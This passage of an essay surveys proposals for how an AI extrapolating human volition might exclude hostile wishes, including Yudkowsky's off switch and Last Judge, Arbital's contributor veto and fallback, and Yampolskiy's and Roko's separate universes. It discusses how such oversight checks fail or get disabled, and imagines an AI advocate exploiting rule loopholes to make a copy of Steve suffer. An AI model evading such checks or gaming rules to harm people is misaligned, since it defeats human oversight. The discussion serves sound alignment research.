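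An AI could judge concern by the zealot's motives, in which case his wishes would count. It could use the designers' idea of well-being, but this would build a moral theory into the rule. Or it could use the victim's own idea of well-being, which would usually give the same answer as asking for the victim's approval. It would be simpler to require approval from everyone who can give it, and apply the test of concern only to wishes about infants and others who can't. Steve would then lose the benefit of kind wishes that he rejects, but he would be safe from zealots who thought they were being kind.

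Requiring the target's approval might not exclude every hostile wish. Cederborg mentioned people who wrote in private diaries about whether they deserved hell. A diarist who decided that he did might approve of other people's wish to see him there, and the rule would then count that wish. Another participant thought such beliefs were largely a product of competition for status and might be errors that don't reflect what people truly value, though he wouldn't want to rely on this. Cederborg also allowed that reflection might lead such a diarist to find hell abhorrent. The AI would at least have to ask the extrapolated diarist, and do so before anyone had tried to persuade him.

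Created minds fare worst under Cederborg's rule and Goodin's, because the tormentor's wish counts in full unless he would give it up himself. The rule protects Steve from someone who creates suffering minds to upset him, since that wish is about Steve, but it doesn't exclude the wish of someone who simply wants the minds to suffer. The bargaining problem also returns, with tormented minds in place of tormented heretics. The more other people care about created minds, the more the tormentors can demand from those people.

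One answer is to protect more beings. Yampolskiy (2019) notes that others have suggested including future people, potential people, animals and other sentient beings in CEV. But a tormentor could ask for minds designed to approve of their own torment, so a being's approval would be a poor test if someone else had chosen its character. Harsanyi's rule handles this case better because it excludes sadism whoever the victim is.

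A designer could combine the two, ignoring any wish that comes from ill will and any wish about a living person who would object to it. This would stop the sadist, the tormentor and the zealot with a living victim. It would not stop a zealot who created new minds because he sincerely wanted to purify them through suffering, or an owner who wanted obedient servants and didn't care whether they suffered, since he wishes them no harm. The animal advocate and others like her could still object on the minds' behalf, but they would have to outweigh everyone who wanted such servants.

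## Keeping every wish and checking the result

Yudkowsky would not filter out hostile wishes. In his plan, the AI extrapolates everyone as they are, and someone may then look at the outcome and stop the AI if it is terrible. The programmers may reject the outcome but may not edit it.

### Why he leaves the filter out

If people still judge compassion better than hatred after long reflection, an extrapolated humanity can decide to ignore hostile wishes without the programmers' help. If the programmers filter out those wishes themselves, they change the result only when humanity would have decided otherwise, and then either humanity or the programmers must be wrong.

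Yudkowsky distrusts the programmers more, including himself. He writes that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He expects the system that replaces the starting design to have a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds humanity forever, but he wants extrapolated humanity to write it. Every added rule also makes the design more complicated and may exclude something good. If the plain extrapolation would have led to a kinder humanity, he would be ashamed to have spoiled that outcome because he didn't trust other people.

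These are good reasons not to write a long list of rights. They are weaker reasons against one narrow rule, because leaving it out can also be a mistake, possibly one that is harder to correct. Suppose a filter wrongly ignores a bereaved parent's wish for a murderer to be punished. Extrapolated humanity could still rewrite the starting design and restore that wish, if enough people thought fairness required it. If the AI wrongly counts a wish for hell and the people who hold it win, their victims may never get a chance to change anything.

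### Advice for al-Qaeda's programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda built the AI. He thought the AI would most likely go wrong and cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He also imagined unusually careful terrorists who could solve the technical problems. They still wanted to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they feared making a mistake that would horrify future Muslims.

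One of the terrorists suggests working out what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine, and then following it. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They need advice that he would also want to give them. Yudkowsky thinks each side would tell the other not to trust its present opinions and to extrapolate what it would think if it knew more. Each would also ask the other to include the whole world, since neither would agree to include only the other's people. The terrorists might ask for a longer extrapolation, expecting everyone to accept Islam eventually.

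He applies the same test to himself. He wouldn't want al-Qaeda's programmers to write their morality into the AI, so he shouldn't write in his own, even as a bill of rights.

This argument clearly rules out a filter that favours one side, such as one that ignores all religious wishes, but it may not rule out a rule that protects everyone alike. Each team would be glad if the other ignored any wish to harm a living person who objected. The terrorists might refuse to follow this rule because they believe they have a duty to punish unbelievers. But they would also dislike giving billions of unbelievers a say, and Yudkowsky supposes that fear of being wrong could persuade them to do so.

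### An off switch but no steering wheel

Yudkowsky would not let the programmers steer the AI, but they could shut it down until it was running irrevocably. They could also leave that decision to a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would see the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a judge would be necessary, but he didn't intend to trust the AI blindly.

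He says that stopping the AI would leave humanity no worse off than before, but that is true only if nobody else is about to launch something worse.

The judge would also have to distinguish a terrible future from an unfamiliar one. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that would horrify people today.

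Arbital illustrates the same difficulty with ancient Greeks, who might reject a peaceful future because nobody in it died gloriously in battle. But if they refused to look, they might miss a programming error that turned the world into paperclips. The entry suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge rejects the future, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to change the result. It also warns that the simulated future might contain things that would take over the mind of anyone who looked at it.

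If the judge rejects the result, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try something else. They might extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Using the imaginary civilisation would be a much stricter filter than any rule against hostile wishes, because it leaves out nearly everyone. Yudkowsky is therefore willing to select people for kindness, but only after including everyone has failed.

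Each new attempt gives the programmers a little more control over the future. Choosing one of three designs takes about 1.6 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 3), and choosing one of sixteen takes four. Yudkowsky thinks they should have "at least three tries", but says anyone who needs more than three is incompetent, even if they save the species.

Arbital gives another reason to stop early. After a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. For example, if every design is bad and the judge misses the problem one time in ten, the chance of approving a bad design is 27 per cent over three attempts and 72 per cent over twelve.

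### Two votes and a fallback

Arbital also proposes a check that doesn't require any living person to look at the future. It is meant for the case where most people would remain selfish however well the AI extrapolated them.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. The result is the Everyone-CEV.
2. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. This Contributor-CEV votes yes or no on the first result. If it votes yes, the AI carries out the Everyone-CEV.
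3. If it votes no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this Fallback-CEV. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out, and otherwise it shuts down safely.

The voters are extrapolated too, so Greeks who had contributed to the project might no longer insist on death in battle. Contributors can veto the result but can't rewrite it, so contributing doesn't give them a larger share of the future.

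The AI also has to delete any thoughts that the extrapolated people have about the check. Otherwise the contributors could steer the future without ever voting no. If they were known to love opera, for example, the rest of humanity might plan an opera house for every town to secure their approval. Arbital's proposal prevents this by extrapolating everyone as if there were no check.

The contributors only have to decide whether the result is too horrible to allow. They must not consider whether the fallback or a new design would suit them better, because they might then reject a good future in the hope of a better one.

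These deletions are hard to combine with the rest of the procedure, because the extrapolated people are supposed to know everything the AI knows, including about the check. The AI would have to remove this fact, and anything that would let them work it out, without changing their other wishes.

### Whom the fallback leaves out

The fallback discards any part of a person that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. Arbital calls this poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the AI include the part of her that would seize power and ignore everyone else. The contributors can reply that if ignoring others is acceptable, they may ignore her and leave that part out, and if it isn't, that part has no claim to be included.

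This works well against the coherent Caligula. He may hate being left out, but he has no principle for calling it unfair. It works less well against a zealot, who may believe that only people carrying out God's will are entitled to act without asking others. In his view the contributors are not carrying out God's will, so he can object to their actions without contradicting himself.

Whether the rule excludes a fanatic depends on his motives. A fanatic who thinks heretics deserve eternal pain would not ask what they wanted and doesn't care about their welfare, so the AI would presumably discard that part of him. A fanatic who would torment heretics to save their souls does care about their welfare as he understands it, so he would pass the test as worded.

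In the discussion of *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg argues that such people can be dangerous without being corrupt or hungry for status. He suggests that some leaders of China's Cultural Revolution might have gone ahead even if they had foreseen the deaths and economic chaos, because they cared more about moral purity. A rule for identifying people who don't care about others could easily miss them.

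It might also miss the people it was designed for. Some of the selfish majority described on Arbital, who want permission to hurt artificial people, might be willing to extrapolate every living human, so they would pass if "others" meant only living humans. The contributors could still vote no a second time, which would protect the artificial people from that majority, but then nobody would get the good future that the fallback was supposed to provide.

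Even an exclusion that missed some hostile people could help a great deal with the bargaining problem. If 1 per cent of people were hostile and the exclusion removed 99 in every 100 of them, ordinary people would not prefer an empty future to a failed negotiation unless hell were 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good. Without the exclusion, the threshold would be 99 times. But a superintelligence might be able to devise a hell that bad, and then the few remaining fanatics could again demand a lot.

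The fallback is a filter, which Arbital calls the "minimum possible filter". It differs from the rules of Harsanyi and Dworkin because the AI uses it only after the contributors have rejected the unfiltered result. The AI also judges how part of a person would treat others, and doesn't need a list of forbidden wishes. If Hitler kept his hatred on two of ten possible paths of reflection, the AI could discard those two and still count the other eight. But somebody must define "care" and "welfare", so the programmers' moral views come back in through those definitions.

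### When the judge says yes

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg discusses an extrapolated person who holds an off switch. He doesn't oppose the idea, but he thinks it is not a substitute for finding a goal that is safe to give the AI.

It could fail in mundane ways. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it because they were sure their goal was right. Sensible people might also disable it if the judge kept saying no and they concluded that the judge was faulty, especially if a rival was about to launch an AI with a goal they knew to be terrible.

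The judge could also work as designed and still approve a disaster. In one of Cederborg's examples, the programmers want to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so they produce a being that resembles him and knows it isn't human. This being sees that the AI will be terrible, but feels so uneasy about interfering with a human project that it approves. The real Steve doesn't object because he never noticed the mistake, and the AI doesn't object because the mistake is part of what defines its goal.

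This being's scruples are far-fetched, but the worry behind the example is reasonable. The Everyone-CEV and the Contributor-CEV would probably come from the same extrapolation method, so a flaw in that method could produce both a bad future and voters who liked it. If a human judge and the Contributor-CEV each miss a tenth of bad outcomes, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one bad outcome in a hundred. But the second check adds nothing if they always miss the same ones.

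Cederborg shows how an apparently sensible safeguard could make this worse. The programmers might require the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced it. That would favour a mind he calls Dave, who approves of a method only if it produces Dave. It would also exclude judges who understood what was wrong with the method, who are the most likely to see the same flaw in the AI's goal.

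Cederborg compares the off switch to a car's brakes, which prevent crashes but also help the driver reach a place where something much worse than a crash happens. Similarly, a judge who stopped every technical failure could help the programmers succeed in building an AI with a dreadful goal. This is a reason to examine the goal as carefully as if there were no judge but, as Cederborg says, not a reason to do without one.

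### A world for each person

People might have less to fear from one another's wishes if they didn't have to share a future. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving everyone a simulated universe that an AI adapts to their own extrapolated volition. The AI would no longer need to combine billions of people's wishes. Users could still visit each other's universes, or share one and separate again if they wanted to.

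Yudkowsky had considered individual futures in 2004 and thought they might be a good place for humanity to end up but a bad place to start, because the change would be one-way. Humanity could decide together to split into separate worlds, but after the split it would have no common procedure for changing the rules between them. The programmers would have to get those rules right the first time, including whether a chimpanzee gets a world. A baby's own volition might not include growing into a human adult, so an AI that followed only that volition might turn the baby into something its parents would mourn.

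The hatch has an advantage he doesn't mention. A majority that can reunite the worlds can also take them away, so an unchangeable rule would protect anyone who feared that others might later become hostile.

Separation protects people much less when they are inside someone else's world. Yampolskiy says that users could be kings, slaves or malevolent actors, and that their universes need not be free of suffering. He adds that the other inhabitants could be "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but feel nothing. But an extrapolated sadist who wanted real victims would know that the zombies felt nothing. Yampolskiy also suggests making users forget that they are in a simulation. This might keep a sadist content, if his extrapolated volition allowed the AI to deceive him.

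If the victims were real, equal shares could be as bad as the lottery that gives fanatics their power in parliamentary CEV. Suppose 1 per cent of people use their worlds for torture, and the same resources can produce 100 times as much harm as good. The other worlds are together worth 0.99 and the torturers' worlds −1, for a total of −0.01. An ordinary person's expected value from the lottery in the earlier example is also −0.01, but here the torture is certain and created minds suffer it.

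Yampolskiy calls his plan strictly better for everyone except people who want others to have worlds that suit them less well. The exception includes spiteful people and many fanatics. He concedes that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage others' universes, or the physical world that runs them, and leaves security for later work.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests separate utopias with some common rules, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon. Each person would have an AI advocate to pursue their extrapolated wishes.

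In the comments, Cederborg tested these rules with Bob, who thinks an AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob's advocate therefore wants to punish Steve, who lives in another utopia. The rules require every created mind to consent enthusiastically to its creation and forbid anyone to torture it. So the advocate creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and who suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. Nobody tortures OldSteve, but Steve regards him as a version of himself and is horrified.

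Roko replied that other AIs could enforce the rules, like police. Cederborg answered that he had already assumed perfect enforcement, and that the advocate would break no rules. If people patched this loophole, an AI much cleverer than them could look for another.

Roko then proposed letting people block a computation in someone else's world by giving up as many resources as it used. This rule would deter cruelty only among people who had a better use for their resources. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could give up nine of their ten shares to wipe out nine people they disliked, and live together on the remaining share. A 55 per cent majority could likewise give up 45 of its 55 shares to destroy everything the minority had.

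Roko also suggested stopping Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg thought that this would require deleting a large part of people's memories, including every conversation about Steve, and that the advocate would still want to look for heretics. Blocking knowledge of Steve also does not protect a victim whom Bob's advocate invents.

Roko admitted having no fully satisfactory answer. Roko thought most people would want a world full of other people with themselves at the top, which would leave those below them worse off than they could be. But a ban on creating such subordinates would also prevent lives that the subordinates might enjoy. Roko thought informed consent was the neatest criterion, perhaps combined with a test of how much of a being's life was miserable. The misery test is more useful for OldSteve, because his creator designed him to consent. It could detect his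 misery even though nobody is torturing him.

Someone would still have to decide how much misery to allow. Roko suggested that the rules could come from a negotiation, with help from AIs, before the separate worlds began. Cederborg replied that this negotiation would need a baseline too, and that a random-dictator baseline would again give an advantage to people who want to hurt others.
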